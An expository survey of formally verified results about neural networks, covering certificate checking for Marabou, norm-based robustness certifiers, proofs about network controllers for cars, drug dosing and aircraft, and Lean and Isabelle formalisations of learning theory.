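The library lemma `max_cases` splits a maximum into two cases, one for each possible value, and applying it twice produces the four rows of the table. The tactic `linarith` then finds the multipliers. The proof uses only the rules for an ordered field (numbers one can add, multiply, divide and compare), with no calculus, probability or topology. The theorem holds without the assumption x₁ ≥ 0.

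### Networks defined in Isabelle

Brucker and Stell (2026), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, define feed-forward networks in Isabelle/HOL in two ways. One model represents a network as a directed graph of neurons, as in textbooks. The other represents it as a sequence of layers, as in TensorFlow, and has a list-based and a matrix-based version. Brucker and Stell recommend the list-based version for proofs about a particular network and the matrix-based version for general reasoning. They prove that the models are equivalent on the networks that both can represent, so a user can move a result from one to another.

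Brucker and Stell's development, published in the Archive of Formal Proofs in November 2025, also has a command that imports trained networks. It reads the files that TensorFlow.js exports, decodes the weights from their 32-bit binary format and defines the network inside Isabelle, so users don't have to copy the weights by hand.

Brucker and Stell took much of the groundwork from existing libraries, including matrices, graph theory, interval analysis and a parser for the file format. They had to add about 30 small lemmas to the matrix library, most of them about converting lists of numbers into vectors and matrices and back, and a definition of the product of a row vector and a matrix. None of these lemmas is difficult, but they had to be proved before any proof about a network could start. The development also includes results on the Lipschitz continuity of networks. Brucker and Stell apply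 their development to a compass model and a network that classifies lines, and describe their case studies as small.

### Checking Marabou's proofs

The number of cases can double with every unit, so larger networks need a verifier to choose the case splits. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a version of the verifier Marabou that exports a certificate when it finds no counterexample. A counterexample doesn't need a certificate, because anyone can check it by running the network on that input.

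Marabou's certificate is a tree. Each branching point records a split, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers. To keep the leaves simple, Marabou gives every hidden unit three variables: its input z, its output h and the difference a = h − z, which is never negative. Splitting on a unit then changes only the bounds on these variables. Either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z ≥ 0 and a = 0. The equations stay the same throughout the tree. For the network above, with the constant 1 written as a variable t whose lower and upper bounds are both 1, they are

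x₁ − x₂ − z₁ = 0
x₁ + x₂ − t − z₂ = 0
h₁ − z₁ − a₁ = 0
h₂ − z₂ − a₂ = 0
h₁ + h₂ − y = 0.

Suppose that we ask for an input with y ≥ 1.01, and consider the leaf where both units are active, so that a₁ = a₂ = 0. The certificate for this leaf consists of the five numbers 1, 1, −1, −1 and 1, one for each equation. Negative multipliers are allowed because these are equations. Multiplying and adding gives

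2x₁ − t + a₁ + a₂ − y = 0.

But the left side is at most 2 − 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.01 = −0.01, so no such input exists. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou found the five numbers.

Marabou has its own checker, but it is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. A rounding error could in principle turn a sum slightly above zero into one slightly below, and the checker would then accept a faulty leaf. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a checker in Imandra, an industrial proof assistant that supports exact arithmetic and can run the same code it reasons about. They had only begun to prove the checker correct. They finished the proof in a later paper, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification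 in Imandra*, which shows that if the checker accepts a tree, Marabou's query has no solution.

The proof works up from the leaves, using the easy direction of Farkas' lemma at each leaf and, at each split, the fact that any solution must satisfy the bounds of at least one branch. Rocq already had proofs of Farkas' lemma, but they depended on a large matrix library and could not be used in Imandra. Desmartin and colleagues therefore restated the lemma for lists of linear polynomials and proved it in nearly 200 lines, including the auxiliary results. They found it harder to show that the polynomials match Marabou's data format. One part of the program looks up a bound by its position in a list, while another goes through the list one item at a time, and they had to prove that both give the same answer.

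Desmartin and colleagues tried the Imandra checker on a network of 137 ReLU units that predicts collisions between two vehicles, and on a robot controller with 32. Marabou had produced 506 certificates, and they ran the checker on the 456 that were smaller than 5 megabytes. It accepted all of them. On average, it took 24.6 seconds per certificate for the collision network and 26.7 for the controller, while Marabou had taken 5.4 and 5.6 seconds to find the proofs. Marabou's own checker took at most a few hundredths of a second. Desmartin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to exact arithmetic and part to their use of lists, which are convenient in proofs but slow to search.

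In their experiments, Desmartin and colleagues switched off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, because Farkas' lemma does not directly justify them. Their theorem starts from Marabou's query, which includes bounds on the hidden units. To get a theorem about the network itself, a user would also have to prove that the query describes the network and that those starting bounds are correct.

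### Bounds from matrix norms

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) avoids case splits by bounding how much a network's outputs can change when its input changes. The operator norm of a matrix M, written ‖M‖, is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two points further apart, so a hidden layer multiplies distances by at most the norm of its matrix, and several layers multiply them by at most the product of their norms. In the network above, the first matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) and stretches every vector by √2. The final layer adds the two hidden units, so its norm is also √2. If the input moves by a distance ε, y therefore changes by at most 2ε.

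For a classifier, Tobler and colleagues compute such a factor L for the difference between each pair of outputs. If the highest output exceeds every other by more than L·ε, no change of size ε to the input can alter the classification. Once the factors are known, certifying an answer requires a few multiplications and comparisons, which took about 8 milliseconds in their tests.

The usual method for computing the norms approaches the true value from below, so anyone who stops early gets a factor that is too small and may certify answers that are not robust. Tobler and colleagues approach it from above, so every value they compute is a valid upper bound. They repeatedly replace M with MᵀM, take the square root of the sum of the squared entries (the Frobenius norm), and then take one further square root for each replacement. For the matrix above, this gives 2 with no replacements, then 1.68,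 1.54 and 1.48, and the values tend to √2 ≈ 1.41.

They wrote and verified the program in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier passes each proof obligation to an automatic solver. Users therefore have to trust more software than a small kernel. Dafny also lacked the linear algebra they needed, so they took three facts as axioms: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that ‖M‖ is at most the Frobenius norm of M, and that ‖MᵀM‖ = ‖M‖². Mathlib has had Cauchy–Schwarz for years, and what the program needs from the other two follows from it quickly. Each entry of Mv is at most the length of a row of M times the length of v, and squaring and adding these gives the Frobenius bound. The other step is

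‖Mv‖² = v·(MᵀMv) ≤ ‖MᵀM‖·‖v‖²,

so ‖M‖² is at most ‖MᵀM‖. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), a Rocq development that also covers rounding, likewise takes standard properties of this norm as its only new axioms. Both projects thus assumed some textbook linear algebra and went ahead. Proving it would have strengthened their results, but they did not have to wait for it.

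Tobler and colleagues tested the program on three image classifiers, with 1,024 hidden units for handwritten digits, 1,536 for small photographs and 1,664 for clothing. The program certified 95.74% of 10,000 digit images against changes of size 0.3, while an earlier, unverified program by Leino and others certified 95.76%. Preparation took 20 minutes for the clothing network and several hours for the photograph network. None of the networks had offsets, because the Dafny specification doesn't handle them yet, although offsets cancel when one compares two inputs. The networks were also specially trained to keep the factors small. This worked badly for photographs, where the classifier was both correct and certified robust on only 35.95% of images. Other architectures reach 78.1% with unverified certifiers.

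Work on the verified program also exposed errors in the earlier certifier. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. This has no meaningful effect on the network's robustness, but the earlier certifier then certified the network as both correct and robust, even to changes of size 1.58, on 98.42% of the test images. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial inputs, slightly altered images that change the classification, for 8,682 of the images it had certified. The earlier certifier also certified any answer in which all outputs were equal, even though an arbitrarily small change can alter the classification in that case.

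### The size and choice of examples

The researchers chose the networks in these projects themselves, and none has more than a couple of thousand hidden units. Desmartin and colleagues picked problems that Marabou solves quickly and left out 50 large certificates, so their timings may be too favourable. Tobler and colleagues needed networks trained for their method. Both projects show that machine-checked results about trained networks are possible with little theory. They can't show how often people fail, because someone who gave up for lack of a theorem would probably not have published anything.

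Still, in the successful projects, developers spent their effort on data formats, list operations and a few facts about norms, and they would need the same for a network ten times as large. As networks grow, running time increases much faster than the number of theorems required, and network verifiers also have limits on large networks.

### Assume the answer, check it, or verify the verifier

A formal proof can assume that a network verifier's answer is correct, for example as the first half of a two-part safety proof like the one by Daggitt and colleagues. This is quick and works with any verifier, but the final theorem is only as reliable as the verifier's code. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that even verifiers designed to give exact answers have bugs and numerical errors, which an attacker could exploit. The errors in the digit certifier show that such flaws can matter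 in practice.

Checking a certificate removes the need to trust the search. The same checker keeps working when the verifier's developers change their heuristics, as long as the certificate format stays the same. *TorchLean* also takes this approach, checking results from outside programs against its own Lean definition of the network. The main drawback is that certificates tend to be extremely large, which limits their use, as Isac, Refaeli and colleagues report in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. This probably can't be avoided in general. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* notes that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so every unsafe network has a short proof that it is unsafe, namely the counterexample. If every safe network also had a short proof of safety, then NP would equal coNP, which is an open question but which most experts doubt. The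 verifier must also be able to produce certificates, and as of April 2025, *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* still listed certified checking for further verifiers as future work.

Proving the verifier correct makes certificates unnecessary, but it usually takes too much effort. Desmartin and colleagues consider it close to infeasible for a mature program such as Marabou. Tobler and colleagues, who cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times the effort of writing it, succeeded because they chose an algorithm simple enough to verify. For a single claim about an existing network, a certificate is the better choice, since it doesn't depend on how the network was trained. A verified program makes more sense for a system that must keep certifying answers as it runs, because the program can do its heavy computation once, in advance.

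### Sigmoid and softmax

ReLU networks are easy to verify partly because they are piecewise linear. The checker by Desmartin and colleagues handles only ReLU and the identity function, though they expect it to extend to other piecewise linear functions. Many networks instead use the sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which has no linear pieces.

Interval bounds still work, because σ is increasing and we only need its values at the ends of an interval. To bound σ(1), for example, we can use the series for e^(−1), whose terms alternate in sign and shrink. Two successive partial sums are 1/3 and 3/8, so e^(−1) lies between them, and σ(1) lies between 8/11 ≈ 0.727 and 3/4. The rest is again arithmetic with fractions. In Isabelle, a proof method called `approximation` finds such bounds automatically. The matrix-norm approach also works, with an extra factor of ¼ for each sigmoid layer, because the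 slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), which is at most ¼.

Exact case-splitting no longer works with the sigmoid, because a linear bound on it leaves some error however finely a verifier divides the inputs. The verifier can usually prove a claim that holds with some margin, but may never settle one that holds with no margin, such as y ≤ 1 for the network above.

Many classifiers end with softmax, which turns outputs z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities e^(zᵢ)/(e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₖ)). The largest output always gets the largest probability, so a proof about which class the network picks can leave softmax out. A proof that the top class has probability at least 0.9 does involve exponentials, but with ten classes it only needs to show that the largest output exceeds every other by at least 4.4. Each of the nine other terms is then at most e^(−4.4) ≈ 0.0123 times the largest, which is less than 1/81, so together they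 are less than a ninth of it. The proof therefore needs only one numerical bound on an exponential, e^(−4.4) < 1/81, for all inputs. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, also use softmax inside their attention layers. Later layers use the resulting values, so a proof has to carry bounds on exponentials through the rest of the network.

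## Machine-checked proofs about networks that control physical systems

A proof that a network-controlled car stays on the road needs more than bounds on the network's output. It must cover the closed loop of network and car for as long as the system runs. Reachability tools automatically compute, step by step, a region that contains every state the system could be in. According to Daggitt and colleagues, these tools' guarantees rarely extend beyond a few hundred steps. A proof by induction can cover a run of any length.

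Daggitt and colleagues write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it and W is the physical world. The two parts of their proof of a safety property Φ are then

ψ(N) and, for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

The theorem about every f does not involve the network's weights, so it still holds if someone retrains the network.

Their tool Vehicle provides a small language for writing ψ. It turns one file into queries for the verifier Marabou, definitions for a proof assistant, and a training objective that rewards networks for satisfying ψ. As of August 2026, it could export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Imandra and Agda (a proof assistant that is also a programming language), but not to Lean.

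### The car in a crosswind

At each time step in the car example, the wind changes by at most 1, and the car's sideways position changes by its velocity plus the wind. A sensor then reports the position with an error of at most 0.25, and the controller's output changes the velocity. As before, ψ requires the output f(x, y) to be within 1.25 of y − 2x whenever the current reading x and the previous reading y are at most 3.25 in absolute value.

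The safety proof is short. Let p and q be the last two positions, d and e the sensor errors at those times, and δ the next change in the wind. The last move, q − p, was the sum of velocity and wind, so the next position is

q + (q − p) + f(q + e, p + d) + δ.

By ψ, the output f equals (p + d) − 2(q + e) + r, where |r| < 1.25. After substitution, p and q cancel and leave d − 2e + r + δ, whose absolute value is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. The absolute value of the next reading is then below 3.25, so ψ applies again. By induction, a car that starts at rest in the middle of the road, in still air, always stays within 3 units of the middle.

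The argument needs only inequalities and induction, and Daggitt and colleagues carried it out in all four proof assistants, including Agda. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle has to use fractions there instead. Fractions are enough for a ReLU network but not for one that uses functions such as tanh. The network in an earlier version of the example, described in *Vehicle* (2022), had more than 20,000 nodes, but its size didn't affect the Agda proof because the weights never entered Agda.

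### A controller that doses an antibiotic

The more demanding example is a device that gives a patient doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. A network computes each dose from five measurements: the drug's concentration in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a limit C_safe.

The model gives the concentration at time t after a dose D as

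C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where V is the volume of blood and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. This formula solves a pair of differential equations. If A is the amount not yet absorbed, then

A′ = −kₐA, C′ = kₐA/V − kₑC,

starting from A = D and C = 0. The Rocq proof does not begin with these equations. Daggitt and colleagues take the formula from a reference work as the definition of concentration and show no derivation, so the theorem applies to patients only if the formula does.

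They could have added the derivation without using any general theorem about differential equations. Differentiating the formula shows that it satisfies the equations, and a short argument shows that no other solution exists. If g is the difference between two solutions for C, then g′ = −kₑg, so g·e^(kₑt) has derivative zero and keeps its starting value of 0. The same argument works for A.

The concentration peaks when its slope is zero, which happens when kₐe^(−kₐt) = kₑe^(−kₑt). Solving for t gives

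t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ),

and at that time the formula simplifies to (D/V)·e^(−kₑt*). For kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5, the peak comes at t* = ln(3.5/4.5)/(−1) ≈ 0.251, and the concentration is then about 0.323·D/V. These rates appear in the command that Daggitt and colleagues print for running the verifier. The Rocq file that they print has the rates the other way round, with kₐ = 4.5 and kₑ = 3.5. The peak then comes at the same time but reaches 0.415·D/V. The Rocq theorem covers both cases, since it requires only that the rates be positive and different, but Marabou's answer holds only for the rates it received.

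The property ψ requires that, for every reading C between 0 and C_safe, the new dose's peak fits under the limit:

C + C(N(x), t*) ≤ C_safe.

Marabou cannot reason about exponentials, so the specification replaces them with fractions just above or below the true values. The exported file sets V = 10 and C_safe = 30, and with its rates the condition becomes approximately

C + 0.0415·N(x) ≤ 30.

For example, at a reading of 20, the network may give a dose of at most about 241. Marabou must verify this limit for every combination of measurements in the permitted ranges, such as ages from 18 to 89 and temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees. It did so for a ReLU network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, which Daggitt and colleagues had trained with Vehicle on the same specification.

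The Rocq theorem covers any number of doses, any time t and any starting reading from 0 to C_safe. If ψ holds and consecutive doses are at least t* apart, the total concentration stays between 0 and C_safe. The proof uses induction on the number of doses. When a new dose arrives, every earlier dose is past its peak, so together they never again contribute more than the current reading C. The new dose adds at most C(N(x), t*), and ψ ensures that the sum is at most C_safe.

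The Rocq file that Vehicle exports declares the network as an unspecified function called `pk` and asserts as axioms, without proof, that `pk` has the properties Marabou reported. In Isabelle, Vehicle makes these properties assumptions of a locale, a named context whose theorems hold if its assumptions do. Someone with a checked certificate could later prove those assumptions and obtain the theorems unconditionally. The user also has to trust Vehicle to translate ψ the same way for Marabou and for the proof assistant.

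The printed axioms do not quite supply what the theorem needs, because they require a dose greater than 0 at every permitted reading, including exactly 30. Any positive dose at that reading breaks the limit, so ψ fails there. Daggitt and colleagues explain that they had to adapt the specification because of Marabou's limitations with strict inequalities, and that the version in the body of their paper, which allows a dose of 0, is sufficient. The excess is tiny, because a separate axiom keeps doses below 0.001 when the reading is above 99% of the limit, and such a dose adds less than 0.00005. Software that withheld the dose at those readings would remove the problem.

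The theorem's statement contains a similar mistake. The total includes only the doses in the sequence and omits any starting concentration, even though that concentration affects the size of the first dose. The theorem therefore describes a patient who begins with no drug in the blood. Neither problem comes from missing mathematics, and Rocq's kernel could not have detected either.

### The mathematics behind the dosing proof

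The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines and cites about 200 different items from libraries. Daggitt and colleagues give approximate counts by module.

| Module | What it provides | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| MathComp | Algebra, numbers and order | 100 lemmas |
| MathComp | Sums, lists and natural numbers | 15 lemmas |
| MathComp Analysis | Derivatives | 25 lemmas |
| MathComp Analysis | Topology and limits | 20 lemmas |
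| MathComp Analysis | Exponentials and logarithms | 20 lemmas |
| Vehicle | Tensors | 15 lemmas |
| CoqInterval | Numerical bounds | 10 calls |
| `lra` | Linear inequalities | 25 calls |

More than half of the lemmas concern algebra, order and other basics, and about a third come from analysis, mostly first-year calculus. The `interval` tactic from CoqInterval, a Rocq library, proves numerical bounds on expressions containing exponentials and logarithms. Here it proves that the fractions in the specification lie above or below the exponentials they replace.

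A user without such a tactic could prove these particular bounds by hand. With kₐ = 4.5 and kₑ = 3.5, for example, e^(−kₑt*) equals (7/9)^3.5, whose square is the fraction (7/9)⁷ ≈ 0.17218. Since 0.4149² is less than that fraction and 0.415² is greater, the exponential lies between 0.4149 and 0.415.

Daggitt and colleagues had to write some of the mathematics they needed because MathComp and MathComp Analysis lacked it. MathComp had no tensors, the arrays of numbers, with any number of dimensions, that Vehicle uses for a network's inputs and outputs. They added tensors in 939 lines, representing them as matrices so that most of the algebra came from the existing matrix library. They also proved that the maximum of two differentiable functions has a derivative wherever the functions differ. They needed this result because the model uses a maximum to make each dose count as zero before the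 patient receives it. The tensors have since been accepted into MathComp, and the result about maxima into MathComp Analysis.

A basic version of tensors took 192 lines in Agda and 1,055 in Imandra. The Archive of Formal Proofs already had tensors for Isabelle, and connecting them to Vehicle took 178 lines. The parts of Vehicle that deal with training and network verifiers total about 64,000 lines, so most of the programming went into software that no proof library would have supplied.

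Daggitt and colleagues completed the dosing proof only in Rocq, but they judge that Isabelle already has most of the necessary lemmas. Imandra can represent all real numbers, but it lacks exponentials, logarithms and interval arithmetic for such functions, as well as limits and derivatives. Every definition in Imandra must be executable, so its developers would need to define e^x through fractions that approach it with a known error. The resulting theorems would come with computations that users could run on concrete inputs. Daggitt and colleagues consider this a nontrivial task, but mostly an engineering one.

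For continuous systems in general, they found that Rocq mainly lacked a general Picard–Lindelöf theorem and the theory of how solutions depend on their starting points. They call these additions modest. In September 2026, *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* reported a Rocq proof of the theorem, including versions that give solutions for all time, and applied it to estimating a robot's tilt. The dosing proof didn't need the theorem because its model has an explicit solution, and Daggitt and colleagues expect their method to extend to other problems of exponential decay. Models of most vehicles and robots have no explicit solution, so proofs about them must reason directly from the equations.

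### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Some proofs use a quantity that the system can never increase. A Lyapunov function V is zero at a resting state, positive everywhere else, and never increases along a solution. A barrier function separates the starting states from the forbidden ones, and its value shows that no solution crosses between them. In both cases, one can calculate the function's rate of change directly from the differential equation, without solving it.

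Take a system x′ = x + u, which runs away from 0 if u = 0, and let a network set u = N(x). Suppose that a network verifier has shown that N(x) lies within ½ of −2x whenever |x| ≤ 1. Write N(x) = −2x + r, with |r| ≤ ½. For V = x², the chain rule gives

V′ = 2x(x + N(x)) = −2x² + 2xr ≤ −2x² + |x|.

This is at most −1 when |x| = 1, so a solution that starts between −1 and 1 cannot leave that interval. The network's part of the proof is a linear property that Marabou could check, and the rest needs only basic calculus, which the libraries of Lean, Isabelle and Rocq all include.

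This proof does not use an existence theorem either. It shows that every solution stays between −1 and 1 for as long as the solution exists. Without an existence theorem, there could in principle be no solution for the result to apply to. For example, the equation x′ = x² with x(0) = 1 has the solution 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1, so a claim about its behaviour at time 2 would not apply to any solution.

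*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) describes a Lean library that includes several versions of Lyapunov's theorem. The main version assumes so little about how the state moves that it covers continuous motion, discrete steps and mixtures of the two, such as a digital controller acting at intervals on a continuous process. The library also has LaSalle's invariance principle, which covers cases where the Lyapunov function V stops decreasing before the system comes to rest. For example, a damped spring with x′ = v, v′ = −x − v and V = x² + v² has V′ = −2v², which is zero whenever v = 0, even if the spring is stretched. But the system can remain at v = 0 only if x = 0 too, so LaSalle's principle shows that every solution converges to the resting state.

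Cohen and Rouhling formalised LaSalle's principle in Rocq in 2017, and a year later Rouhling verified a controller for the inverted pendulum, a rod that has to balance on its end. Doll and Shames have so far tried their library on simple systems without neural networks, such as x′ = −rx.

Their small-gain theorem could be useful for networks, though. It concerns two components in a feedback loop that amplify signals by factors of at most γ₁ and γ₂. If γ₁γ₂ < 1, the loop amplifies disturbances by a bounded factor. A ReLU network that maps 0 to 0 amplifies signals by at most its Lipschitz constant, which the matrix-norm methods described earlier can bound. If that constant is 2 and the physical process has γ₂ = 0.4, the loop amplifies a disturbance to the network's input by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 at that input. This calculation doesn't require case splits on the network's units.

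Doll and Shames found two relevant gaps in Mathlib in July 2026. Mathlib's existence theorem guarantees a solution only for a limited time, and they write that without a version for all time, nobody can complete a Lean proof that a resting state of a differential equation is stable. But a user can extend the existing theorem to all time for closed loops whose velocity f is Lipschitz with the same constant K everywhere. Within distance a = |f(x₀)|/K of the starting state x₀, the speed is at most |f(x₀)| + K·a = 2K·a, so the theorem gives a solution for a time of a/(2K·a) = 1/(2K). This time does not depend on x₀, so the user can repeat the step indefinitely, starting each time from where the last solution ended, and join the pieces.

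The libraries also lack Carathéodory's existence theorem, which covers control signals that vary irregularly over time. A digital controller holds its output constant between updates, so a user can apply the ordinary existence theorem to each interval in turn. Both gaps require extra work, but neither prevents a proof about a typical network controller.

Finding a Lyapunov or barrier function V is often harder than checking it. *LLM2Cert* (October 2026) used a language model to write certificates, and Lean and automatic solvers to check them. Other researchers train a neural network to serve as V. That network and its derivative must then be verified too, which remains difficult at scale.

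### KeYmaera X

The most advanced results about networks in continuous systems come from KeYmaera X, a proof assistant built for systems that mix computation and motion. Its logic represents these systems as programs that can choose values, follow a differential equation and repeat, and its formulas can express that a property holds after every possible run.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a simplified car at position p > 0 that must never reach 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and acts at least every T seconds. The safe choices are those with p + T·v > 0, because the car then remains at a positive position until the next decision. Once KeYmaera X has proved that any sequence of such choices is safe, a network N is safe if

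p > 0 ⇒ p + T·N(p) > 0.

This again splits the problem into a property ψ and a theorem about every controller that has ψ. KeYmaera X can derive ψ from the description of the safe choices, so the user does not have to guess it.

For realistic vehicles, ψ usually contains products and squares. For example, a car at speed v with braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Marabou and similar verifiers accept only linear conditions, so *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces NCubeV. This tool encloses polynomial conditions between linear ones, passes the linear conditions to an ordinary verifier, and checks any apparent counterexample against the original polynomial. Vehicle cannot yet call NCubeV because NCubeV does not support the current standard format for such queries.

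Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that advise pilots on how to avoid a collision, using a description of safe advice that others had already proved correct. The networks have 270 ReLU units. Their advice depends on the system's previous advice, and there were eight cases to check. For another aircraft in level flight, two cases were found safe, each after less than half an hour of computation. In each of the other six, NCubeV found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, the first two cases also had counterexamples.

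Prebet and colleagues proved that a set of highway driving rules prevents collisions with the car ahead or behind, however long the trip. They then trained a network in a simulator and found that the network broke them, with 538 examples of unsafe behaviour in the simulator's default traffic. They had already discovered that the simulator did not match its written specification. Its "brake" action lowered the car's target speed instead of slowing the car, so braking at a speed of 10 with a target of 20 would make the car accelerate to 15.

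No missing theorem stopped either project. Teuber and colleagues say the main bottleneck for further case studies is a shortage of controllers that are safe over unlimited time.

These results require trusting more software than a proof in Lean or Rocq does. KeYmaera X uses outside programs such as Mathematica, as Doll and Shames point out, and no kernel checks NCubeV's answer. Daggitt and colleagues add that Teuber and colleagues joined the two halves of their proof on paper. Researchers have also built KeYmaera X's logic inside the general-purpose proof assistants Isabelle, Rocq and PVS, and Isabelle has other tools for systems that combine discrete steps with continuous motion. Daggitt and colleagues expect Vehicle to work with all of these, but their own Isabelle example covers only the car in the crosswind.

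### Noise, spatial processes and delays

The proofs so far assume that disturbances have fixed limits. If noise can be arbitrarily large, the best available guarantee is a small probability of failure. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses a barrier function B whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If B is never negative and is at least 1 on the forbidden states, then the probability of ever reaching them from x is at most B(x). For example, suppose x starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by 1.3 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 0.9, so the expected value of B(x) = x/10 never rises, and the probability of ever reaching 10 is at most B(1) = 0.1.

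There appears to be no published machine-checked version of this theorem, but it would not be hard to prove. Let qₙ(x) be the probability of reaching a forbidden state from x within n steps. Then q₀ ≤ B, because q₀ is 1 on the forbidden states and 0 elsewhere. For any permitted x, qₙ₊₁(x) is the average of qₙ over the possible next states. If qₙ ≤ B everywhere, this average is at most the average of B, which is at most B(x). The induction uses only basic facts about averages and probabilities. Checking the condition for an actual network is harder, because a verifier has to bound an average over the noise for every state. In continuous time, the usual proof also needs Itô's formula, which Lean users can find in MathFin but not in Mathlib.

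A proof about a controller for a furnace or a flexible wing involves partial differential equations. Existing formal work covers particular equations. *On the Formalization of the Heat Conduction Problem in HOL* (2022) treats heat conduction, and lists earlier proofs about one-dimensional waves in Rocq and in Mizar, an older proof assistant. Once a network adjusts the heating in response to the temperature, there is usually no explicit solution. An engineer could approximate a metal rod by 100 points, which gives 100 ordinary differential equations, and the methods above apply to those. But a proof about the rod itself would also need a bound on the approximation error, and the standard bounds use Sobolev spaces, which Mathlib lacked in early 2026. This missing theory would delay a proof for much longer than the gaps in ordinary differential equations would.

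Delays can make a safe controller unsafe. Without a delay, x′ = −x always settles at 0. If the controller reacts to a measurement that is τ seconds old, the equation becomes x′(t) = −x(t − τ), and for τ = 2 the state swings ever more widely. The future now depends on the state's whole history over the last τ seconds, so a Lyapunov function has to take a curve as its input instead of a list of numbers. No library seems to have a stability theory for such equations. But if the model moves in discrete steps, a delay of k steps only requires the state to include the last k readings. The proof can then use ordinary induction, as it did for the car, whose controller also used the previous reading.

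## Formalised theory of learning and training

The proofs about single networks and controllers mostly used arithmetic and first-year calculus, which the libraries already had. Theorems about learning cover every network that training might select, or the random course of training itself. People formalising these theorems had to build much of the theory first.

In an early example from 2016, Bentkamp proved in Isabelle that deep networks can represent some functions with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones. His theorem is about networks that multiply signals, but ReLU networks show the same effect. On inputs from 0 to 1, the function T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Ten copies of T in sequence use 20 hidden units and produce a zigzag with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear pieces. A single hidden layer of m units produces at most m + 1 pieces, so it needs at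 least 1,023 units for the same function. Such a theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) report in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* that Bentkamp developed Isabelle libraries for matrix rank, polynomials in several variables and integration to support his proof.

Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019), used Lean to prove that an algorithm can learn decision stumps, which classify a number as positive if it is at most some threshold θ. The proof takes a few lines on paper. The algorithm uses the largest positive example as its threshold, so it errs only on numbers between that example and θ. If any of the n examples falls in the interval just below θ that has probability ε, the error rate is at most ε. The probability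 that they all miss this interval is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so about 460 examples give an error rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence.

This argument has two gaps. If a single number has positive probability, there may be no interval with probability exactly ε. The argument also assumes that the algorithm's result is measurable, which means probability theory can assign probabilities to statements about it. Textbooks often assume this without proof, as Sonoda and colleagues point out, but the Lean proof had to establish it.

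In Rocq, IBM's FormalML project worked on training procedures. In *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, Vajjha (2022) proved Dvoretzky's theorem, a general result about methods that approach a target using noisy observations, and built a library of probability theory in the process.

### Rademacher complexity

Sonoda and colleagues formalised in Lean one of the standard tools for bounding the gap between training error and true error. Take a class of functions f and a sample x₁, …, xₙ, and give each example a random sign σₖ, either 1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match the signs. It is the average, over all 2ⁿ sign patterns, of

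sup |(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ))/n|,

where sup stands for the least upper bound over all f in the class. If the class contains only the constant function 1 and n = 2, the four patterns give 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the complexity is ½. For n = 10,000 it is about 0.008. If the class contains functions with values ±1 that match every pattern, its complexity is 1 for any n.

Let R be the average of this quantity over all samples, and suppose that |f| ≤ b for every f in the class. The main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class has a sample average within

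2R + b·√(2·ln(1/δ)/n)

of its true average. The proof first compares the sample with an imaginary second sample. Swapping an example with its counterpart does not affect the probabilities, so one can introduce random signs, and this step gives the term 2R. McDiarmid's inequality gives the other term. Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 2b/n, and the inequality shows that such a quantity is rarely far above its expected value. Isabelle's Archive has had McDiarmid's inequality since 2023, but Sonoda and colleagues had to prove it from scratch in Lean.

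Measurability was a problem here too. A network's weights can take uncountably many values, and the supremum of uncountably many gaps may not be measurable. Mathlib covers only countable families. Sonoda and colleagues therefore proved the theorem for countable classes first, then extended it to classes whose functions vary continuously with their parameters. The extension works because the supremum over all parameters of such a class equals the supremum over a countable dense set of them.

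This step requires continuity. Suppose the n examples are random numbers between 0 and 1, and fₐ is 1 at the number a and 0 elsewhere. The largest gap over all a is 1/n, reached when a is one of the examples. But a given countable set of values of a almost surely contains none of the examples, so the largest gap over that set is 0.

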